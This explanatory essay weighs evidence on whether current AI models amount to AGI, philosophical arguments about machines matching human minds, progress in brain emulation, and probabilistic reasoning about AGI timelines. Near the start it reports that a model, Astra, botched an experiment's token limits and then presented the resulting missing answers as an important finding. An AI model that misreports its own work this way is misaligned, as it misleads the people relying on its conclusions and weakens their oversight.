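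Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it sets for employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score does not mean they are 65% of the way to automation. Epoch AI would have rejected the same work from a person or sent it back for revision.

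Partial success can be of limited use. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and someone would have had to go through the experiment to find the mistake. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while one of the organisation's designers made a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

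Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. Two of them led Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so high benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

Yet Fable 5, an older model, had already completed 15.8% of the freelance projects to a professional standard. Differences between the trials could explain this. A freelance project comes with what the agent needs to complete it, whereas an Epoch AI employee has to know how the organisation likes things done. Epoch AI had also removed a basic charting task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can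 do makes the models look less useful than they are. 11 tasks from one research organisation also cannot represent office work in general.

Models can do a considerably larger share of tasks when the standard is lower. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked experienced workers to rate AI output on text-based tasks from their occupations, and collected more than 60,000 ratings. MIT Sloan reports that the models did a minimally sufficient job, with no editing, on roughly 50% to 75% of the tasks. When tasks were ten times longer, the success rate fell by only six or seven percentage points. But an employer who wants more than minimally sufficient work may still need a person.

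Most jobs also require people to handle several tasks at once while priorities change. The ORGWorld benchmark tests this with simulated nine-hour workdays in which AI agents must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the simulated days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Because the models differ so much, one model's result may be a poor guide to what AI in general can do.

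The remaining weaknesses can be hard to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 a series of difficult assignments. He thought its plan for a new business would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students. When he asked it to turn a famously demanding 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into something enjoyable, it produced an accurate but joyless website with tests and, after he complained, a childish game about ringing bells. It corrected each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had not identified any of them itself. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste. A professional designer can also misread a vague request, so one person's experience with one assignment does not establish the cause.

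### Memory, learning on the job and physical work

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory in 2025, but models can now use much more text at once. In one OpenAI test, a model must find the right one of eight similar passages in a very long text. Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% on texts of between about 500,000 and a million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

Long projects can exceed even that. Models used to deal with this by summarising their earlier work, but a summary might leave out why an attempted repair had failed. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Astra can keep notes and search the full text of its earlier work. This gives it a usable record, but the model does not change. A person who has spent six months in a job, by contrast, has usually also picked up habits and a sense of what matters that they could not easily write down.

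The evidence on whether notes can make up for this is mixed. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra worked out new rules within a single game more efficiently than most people. In Epoch AI's design task, Fable 5.1 did not learn the organisation's style from examples of good charts. Neither trial followed a model for months in the same job with regular feedback from colleagues, which is how employees normally learn.

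There is even less evidence about physical work. Every work trial described here took place on a computer, and Mollick's definition of AGI excludes dealing with the physical world. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests includes driving and the Wozniak coffee test, which requires a robot to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The driverless-car company Waymo has published comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, but its cars and GPT-6 Astra are different systems. As the AGI Society points out about the Navier–Stokes proof, one AI system can't necessarily do everything that several can do between them.

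### Has AGI arrived?

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models have general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence means being competent in many fields and strong within them, and no individual person is good at everything. If we say that individual people have general intelligence, they argue, we should say the same of these models.

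In the university's account of the argument, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle level is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues held that models had reached the lower two levels and that AGI does not require the highest. A model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would arguably reach the highest level, at least in one field.

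Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that models can be intelligent even though they make things up, because people have false memories and biases and we still call them intelligent. They also argue that a model doesn't need a body to be intelligent, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They reject definitions based on profitability because an intelligent system might make money, but that isn't what makes it intelligent. These replies work well against the claim that a machine with such faults cannot be intelligent at all, but they do less to establish capability parity. Hawking's example shows that intelligence does not depend on physical movement, but jobs such as plumbing still require it. Most people also get better at a job over several months, an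 ability that none of the three levels tests directly.

Industry leaders made the claim more loosely. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said of AGI in September 2026, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society noted that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed. For some of these, including Turing's, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

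People can agree on all the results so far and still reach different verdicts, as the table shows.

| Standard for AGI | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: the breadth and depth of an individual person's intelligence | Expert results in several fields | Yes |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Often expert, with lapses of taste and judgment | Almost |
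| ARC Prize: able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | More efficient than typical people, but only in small, closed games | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | 15.8% of freelance projects for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, all done on a computer | Not by Fable 5 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Not by GPT-5 |

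The 57% is an average of ten equally weighted abilities, so a perfect memory would have raised GPT-5 only to 67%. The same answers would give a different total if the scores were combined differently. Someone who thinks a mind is only as general as its weakest ability could multiply the ten scores, which would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for memory. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cites a milder method, which penalises uneven abilities and cuts GPT-5's score to about 24%.

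The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage tried to avoid this kind of argument by agreeing on a test in advance. They chose ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence that a system was general. Marcus cited these criteria in his response to Huang. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours, translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the translation task. The book is harder to score because critics disagree even about which human-written books deserve prizes.

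Information Age quotes two Australian critics with different objections. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney says that AGI has no definition stable enough for anyone to judge whether Astra qualifies. More test results would not resolve her objection unless people first agreed on what to measure. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicts that Astra will fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, which anyone with access to the model can check. Even if Walsh is right, Chen and colleagues could keep their conclusion, because they do not think a general intelligence has to be able to do everything that people can.

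## Why think a computer could match a human mind at all?

Walsh's prediction is about one model, and a later model might do better. Testing the machines we have now cannot settle the more general question of whether any computer could match a human mind.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave two arguments that people can build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, one based on the brain and the other on evolution. Machine learning's success since then provides a third. All three arguments are about performance. Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone, so a machine can count as intelligent whether or not it is conscious.

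### The emulation argument

Whole brain emulation means running a working simulation of a particular brain, built from a scan of it. It may be a terrible way to make an intelligent machine, but the argument only needs it to be possible. In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can calculate what any physical system does, to any accuracy we choose.
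3. A computer that calculated accurately enough what a brain does, and had suitable inputs and outputs, would behave as intelligently as the brain's owner.
4. So a large enough computer could behave as intelligently as a person.

Chalmers defends a stronger version. His second premise is that we will soon be able to emulate a brain, and he concludes that human-level AI will exist unless something stops us from using that ability. He supports this premise partly by claiming that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and partly by pointing to the steady progress of science. Only the first bears on whether emulation is possible, while the second is a forecast that someone could reject and still accept the simple version.

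Most scientists accept the first premise. Chalmers points out that every organ of the body seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. A dualist in the tradition of René Descartes would disagree, holding that a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness. He finds little evidence for this strong form of it, but he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

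The second premise is the physical Church-Turing thesis. In 1936, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church separately proposed definitions of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The two definitions cover the same calculations, and an ordinary computer can do all of them if it has enough time and memory. The physical thesis is the broader claim that such a computer could approximate any process in nature. Nobody has proved it, and mathematics alone could not, because it is partly a claim about physics. The main evidence is that physicists can compute approximate numerical answers from the known laws. If the brain relied on a process that no program could approximate, the premise would be false.

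"To any accuracy" does not mean that an emulation would predict a person's whole life. A computer model can produce realistic weather, but it can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, because small errors in the starting data grow too large. Likewise, an emulation might soon say different things from the original person without being any less intelligent.

The thesis also sets no limit on how long the calculation may take. The best general methods for simulating many interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer need resources that grow exponentially with the number of particles. If human intelligence depended on that level of detail, emulation would be hopeless even if the premise were true. Researchers generally hope that a much coarser description, of neurons and their connections, will be enough.

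### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose use Gödel's theorem to reject the second premise. Suppose a program produces exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician can establish, and that it is consistent, meaning it never contradicts itself. Gödel's method then yields a statement that the program cannot produce. Lucas and Penrose say the mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the program does not match the mathematician.

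The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel's method shows only that if the program is consistent, the statement is true, and the program can prove this too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the program is consistent. A program that matched a human mathematician would be enormously complicated, and nobody has explained how a person could check its consistency. Mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, so a program that matched one exactly might not be consistent.

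Chalmers has a different reply to Penrose, who thinks that the brain is a mechanical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, Chalmers says, we could build an artificial system that uses the same processes. This leaves open the possibility of an intelligent machine, but the machine would not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Anyone defending the claim about computers therefore needs the reply about consistency.

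Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the difference between human minds and computers might never show up in practice. For any theorem people have proved, some program can produce the proof. Their argument is about everything a mathematician could ever establish, which no judge or employer tests.

### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith object to emulation for a different reason. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that no mathematics can model a system as complex as the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument in eight steps, of which these are the main ones:

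1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, for systems whose next step depends on more of their history than the last step or two, and whose behaviour cannot be averaged without losing information. They think statistical models cannot adequately capture such behaviour.

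Rapaport first replies that Landgrebe and Smith say "cannot" but give evidence only for "cannot yet". They say they mean mathematical impossibility, and their example is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They argue that known mathematics is inadequate, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never happen. Physicists before Newton could have been equally pessimistic about the invention of calculus. Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith take their account of complex systems from specialists who believe that such systems are algorithmic.

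His second reply is more important, because it would hold even if the brain were impossible to model. Two programs can sort a list into the same order using different steps, and a machine might likewise match what people can do without copying how the brain does it. Researchers who want human-level AI mostly want the results, and human ability varies widely, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within that range. If Rapaport is right, the second premise is false.

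He also denies that a model has to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that only a mathematical proof can give, but human drivers don't have it. People get by with a partial and often mistaken picture of the world, and a machine might do the same. The closest Landgrebe and Smith come to a proof is their claim that the errors in any approximation of a complex system grow exponentially. That would be a serious problem for predicting a particular person's behaviour, but much less of one for building a machine that behaves sensibly.

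### The Chinese room

Searle objected to a claim people often add to the emulation argument, that such a computer would understand what it said. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

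The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand. Philosophers still disagree about this. But Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so his thought experiment gives no reason to doubt that a program could produce them. It hardly matters to someone who wants a machine that can do a lawyer's job rather than one with the same inner life as a human.

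Chalmers thinks a machine could have a mind like ours. In his view, a system that duplicated both the brain's internal computational structure and its outputs would also duplicate the important parts of mental life. An accurate emulation of the brain would do both. A language model does not copy the brain's structure, so his argument does not apply to it.

### How far has emulation got?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a worm's. The latest major review of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which may only reproduce the behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood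 memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death and build a working model from both. The table shows their progress on each step as of 2025. The neuron counts are from the team's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

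| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in several individuals | About half | Basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every signal | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
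| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Nothing yet beyond tests of computing capacity |

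The worm is the most discouraging case. Scientists have had a map of its 302 neurons for decades, according to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026). Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* describes more than 25 years of largely unsuccessful attempts to simulate the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues are more positive because worm models can now reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body, though by their own definition this does not make any of the models a faithful emulation.

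Researchers have made faster progress with the fruit fly. In October 2024, FlyWire, a project in which scientists and volunteers corrected an AI's tracing of brain images, published a complete map of a female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) has since mapped a male's entire central nervous system. Their map includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body, so researchers can now connect a model of the fly's brain to a model of its muscles.

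Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much of a fly's behaviour follows from the wiring alone. In their model, each neuron adds up its incoming signals, which fade with time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When neuron j fires, it changes the voltage of neuron i by

W × A(i,j),

where A(i,j) is the number of connections from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other neurons. W is a constant that is the same for every connection in the brain. It was the only number Shiu and colleagues adjusted to make the model work. They took everything else from the map and from earlier research.

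When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. This happened in every run. After they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it happened in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's wiring.

They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, and checked the predictions by activating the same neurons with light in living flies. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%. Only 14 of the types move the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The better evidence is that 10 of the 11 types the model picked out did move it.

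The model's errors seem to come from biology it leaves out. It missed a neuron type called Phantom, which probably works by silencing another neuron that would otherwise hold the response back. Neurons in the model are inactive until something stimulates them, so there was nothing for Phantom to silence. The model also missed a type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, chemical signals that a wiring map does not show. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists other things missing from the map, including the exact strength of each connection and the delay before a signal arrives.

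In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a full emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a neural network with a worm's wiring could also control a digital fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A flexible enough learning method can apparently produce lifelike movement from the wrong animal's wiring, so a video of a walking fly is poor evidence of emulation. The same caution applies to the fly brains that hobbyists have made play video games. Mineault reports that the one playing the rhythm game Beat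 Saber had been overtrained on a single track and could not play others.

Comparing a model's internal activity with a real animal's is a better test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a digital fruit fly that Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented in November. McGill's team linked the fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies making similar movements. Activating the same neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

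None of this transfers easily to people. Fly brains are much alike, and their wiring determines most of a fly's behavior. Mineault notes that far more depends on learning in mammals. Researchers can map a dead brain slowly, but they have to record a living one in real time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult. Emulating a human brain would therefore require inferring how neurons behave from their structure, which nobody yet knows how to do. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short version of the review, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

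Mapping would also be expensive. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. AI is making the tracing cheaper, so the eventual price could be far lower.

The slow progress is weak evidence against the simple emulation argument, because missing data are enough to explain it. It is stronger evidence against Chalmers's premise that we will be able to emulate a brain before long, although he allowed centuries for this.

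### The evolution argument

Chalmers's second argument does without brain scans:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical means and without a miracle.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops us, there will be human-level AI.

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding of what it was making. People have both, so Chalmers thinks they should be able to build a comparable intelligence much faster. Engineers also don't have to copy nature's solution. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

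The second premise is less secure than it looks, partly because evolution may have been extremely lucky. We could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so the fact that it evolved here tells us little about how likely it was. Even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion billion, the people on that planet will find that the first premise is true. Chalmers mentions the objections that evolution may have been lucky or may have needed a history too complex for us to repeat, but he thinks the argument still makes a reasonable initial case.

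Directed search has advantages that evolution lacked. Evolution had to wait for useful mutations, whereas a training program calculates which small changes to a network's connections will reduce its errors. A language model also learns from text by people who are already intelligent. But we can't infer from these advantages how much searching remains. Some researchers argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but needs resources that grow too fast to be met in practice. If they are right, a computer could be capable of matching a human mind in principle, yet it would be impractical to get there by learning from data.

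The argument also doesn't show by itself that a computer could match a human mind. Evolution made intelligence out of living cells, so someone who agrees with Penrose about the brain could accept both premises and conclude that we will one day grow intelligent machines in a laboratory. To reach a conclusion about computers, we have to add the physical Church-Turing thesis or point to computers that already do what minds do.

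### The record of learning systems

Such computers barely existed when Chalmers was writing in 2010. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he acknowledged that AI researchers had a long history of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. At that time, the field's record offered little evidence that a computer could match a human mind.

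The argument is much stronger now:

1. Computers have learned to do many things that people once thought only a human mind could do.
2. They learned most of them by broadly similar methods, without anyone writing out the rules.
3. So computers can probably learn to do the rest.

Unlike the other two arguments, this one is about computers that exist. But its premises could both be true and its conclusion false, because the abilities computers have learned so far are not a random sample of human abilities. Developers have done best where there is plenty of text to learn from, as in conversation, or where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. There is much less text, and much less that a program can check, for abilities that people acquire over months in a job or by working with their hands. Success on the first kind of task is therefore only moderate evidence that computers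 will succeed on the second.

The record is more decisive against people who said a particular thing could not be done. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport replied in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he did not think it understood what it was saying. Since then, judges in fifteen-minute conversations have been unable to reliably tell GPT-5 from a person. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that fifteen minutes with a stranger is not "any" conversation, but they had claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data.

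The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection has held up better. From the 1960s onward, he argued that skilled people do not work by consulting rules. An experienced driver sees what to do without running through instructions, and learned to do so by having a body and spending years in traffic. Dreyfus concluded that programs made of explicit rules would never have this skill. Most AI researchers of the time were writing such programs, and many of their projects stalled in roughly the way he expected.

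Chalmers points out that Dreyfus's argument does not rule out other kinds of machine. If the brain works by processes below the level of rules and symbols, an artificial system can use such processes too. Neural networks do, and nobody has to give a language model rules for making a joke. Dreyfus was right about the programs he was criticising, but his point about rules does not apply to the neural networks that replaced them.

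His point about bodies is harder to assess. Language models have learned a surprising amount without one, including how to write convincingly about experiences they have never had. But Segersven's climbing model was unconvincing about fear, and McGill's team had to add legs and bristles to their fly before they could study how it walks. The best reply is that a computer can have a body, since engineers can put it in a robot or a simulated world and let it learn there. If intelligence needs a body, developing it may take longer and cost more, but that doesn't mean a computer can't control the body.

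These arguments also don't establish when human-level AI would arrive or what it would cost. Chalmers stipulated that "before long" meant within centuries. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, but that was his own estimate and did not follow from his premises. He mentioned cost only in a footnote on "defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that might stop people from using their capacity to build such a machine. He remarked that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that we never had the capacity, and that the difference didn't matter much for his purposes. If it counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if nobody ever has the resources to build the machine.

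## If it is possible, is it only a matter of time?

Chalmers concluded that human-level AI will exist unless something stops us from building it. People who say it is only a matter of time usually also mean that nothing will stop us permanently.

### The argument that it has to happen eventually

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a 2016 talk, gives the best-known version of the argument. It rests on three assumptions:

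1. Intelligence is information processing in a physical system.
2. We will keep improving our intelligent machines.
3. Human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible.

Harris concludes that we will eventually build machines more intelligent than ourselves. If the question is only whether machines will match us, the argument doesn't need the third assumption.

He supports the second assumption by pointing to the value of intelligence. People want to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand the economy, so they will keep improving machines if they can. He thinks only a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could stop them permanently. He also says the speed of progress does not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

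That last claim is wrong as it stands, because progress can continue forever without passing a certain point. Chalmers gives an example when he discusses whether intelligent machines would keep designing better ones. A 10% improvement might lead to a 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but they would total only about 21%. A machine that had to become 30% better to match us would never do so.

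Progress also has to be of the right kind. Harris wrote in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015) that "we need only continue to produce better computers". Faster computers have since helped enormously, but only because researchers had learning methods that could use them.

Harris could reply that it would be an odd coincidence if progress levelled off just short of human ability. Ben Goertzel, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". This is a good reply for mathematics, where machines already surpass nearly everyone, but it is weaker for abilities that machines learn by imitating people. In those cases the human level is set by the examples, and an imitation can fall short wherever the examples leave something out.

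Chalmers is more careful than Harris about what could go wrong. Each step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters", and he doesn't think that facts about AI itself can rule out a war, a ban or a loss of interest. After hearing an early version, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that the phrase meant "absent anything that may get in the way", and that Chalmers had refused to define AI. The published paper addresses both complaints by defining the terms and not counting a simple lack of ability as a defeater. Counting it would make Chalmers's conclusion nearly true by definition.

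His conclusion is still conditional. It supports "only a matter of time" only if people keep trying for long enough and no defeater is permanent. Harris is right that a temporary halt only causes a delay, but a halt could be permanent without a catastrophe. Airlines flew passengers on Concorde for 27 years, gave it up in 2003 largely for commercial reasons, and have not offered supersonic flights since. Cost might also halt work on human-level AI.

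### Adding up the yearly chances

We can make "eventually" more precise with a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet. Suppose a human-level machine is possible and the hazard rate is a constant 2%, chosen only for illustration. The chance that nobody builds one within a century is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that somebody does is about 87%. That chance approaches 100% over longer periods.

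Now suppose the rate starts at 2% but falls steadily, halving every ten years. The chance that anybody ever builds the machine is only about 26%, and more than half of that chance comes in the first decade.

The difference lies in what the yearly rates add up to. If their total grows without limit, the event will happen sooner or later. If the total never exceeds some number S, and the individual rates are small, the chance that the event ever happens is about

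1 − e^(−S).

In the halving example, each year's rate is about 93.3% of the previous year's, so S = 0.02 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 0.30, which gives 26%.

A falling rate does not always prevent the event. If the chance is 1 in 50 this year, 1 in 51 next year, and so on, the sum of these chances still grows without limit, though very slowly.

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
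|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% | Certain |
| Starts at 2%, halves every ten years | 14% | 23% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 in 50, then 1 in 51, 1 in 52 and so on | 17% | 38% | 67% | Certain |
| Starts at 2%, doubles every ten years | 25% | 87% | Certain | Certain |

The four cases look much alike for the first ten years, so we would learn very little about which case we were in from a decade without a human-level machine. Anyone who is sure it will happen eventually therefore needs some reason to think the rate will stay high enough.

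The table also applies only if the machine is possible. Someone who is only 90% sure of that should replace "certain" with 90%.

### What could change the rate

The rate would fall if researchers used up their best ideas and each advance became harder than the last, if investors lost interest, or if governments restricted the work. A thirty-year ban followed by a return to 2% a year would only delay the machine by thirty years. A permanent halt could prevent it altogether, even if such a halt is unlikely in any given year. Suppose each year brings a 2% chance of a human-level machine and a 0.5% chance of something that ends the research forever. The machine then has an 80% chance of coming first, because 2 is 80% of 2.5.

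More spending would speed up progress, and so would using AI systems to do AI research. Both have been happening. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, and for the first time gave other models a significant role in supervising the training.

Progress on software tasks has been faster than many forecasters expected. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. On April 20, 2026, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. In a survey that opened that day, experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to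 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

None of this fits the case where the hazard rate halves every ten years, at least for work people do on a computer. But nobody can observe the hazard rate directly. Fast progress in software may do little to help a machine learn a job over six months or mend a pipe. If one missing ability requires an idea nobody has had yet, the rate depends mostly on how soon somebody has it.

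Other pressures slow progress. OpenAI briefly delayed Astra to add safety tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned in October that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). A bad enough incident could lead governments to impose a much longer delay. Spending also cannot grow faster than the economy forever, so it can speed up progress only for a while.

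### Estimating the rate from failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to estimate the chance of AGI while ignoring nearly everything about the machines. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns only how much work has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet.

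His starting point was a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was

(N + 1) / (N + 2).

Davidson applied the rule to years without AGI. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 of them, so the rule gave a 65/66 chance of another and a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. To find the chance of no AGI through 2036, we multiply 65/66 × 66/67 and so on for 16 years. Most of the numbers cancel, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, which means a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

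The trouble is that the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the very first year of research. Davidson therefore chose a much lower starting chance, based partly on how often other ambitious technologies have succeeded. His central figure was 1 in 300. In his model, the chance after n years of failure is then

1 / (300 + n).

After 64 years without AGI, the estimated chance of developing it in a given year has fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off, unless we initially expected it to come quickly.

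Unlike in the case of exhausted ideas, the chance here falls even if the research gets no worse, because the isolated person has learned that the problem is probably harder than it might have been. As in the 1-in-50 example, the chance falls too slowly to prevent eventual success. To allow for the possibility that AGI would never come, Davidson separately gave 10% of the initial weight to its being impossible.

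Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also measured it by researchers' working years and by growth in computing. Both were rising quickly, which raised his central estimates for 2036 to 8% and 15% respectively. He combined the methods using weights he set by intuition, and got about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

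A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the model, called the model useless because there was never a clear "first trial" at building AGI and so no sensible probability to give it. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the method can work even if research doesn't literally consist of separate trials. He agrees that the inputs are very subjective, and they largely determine the result.

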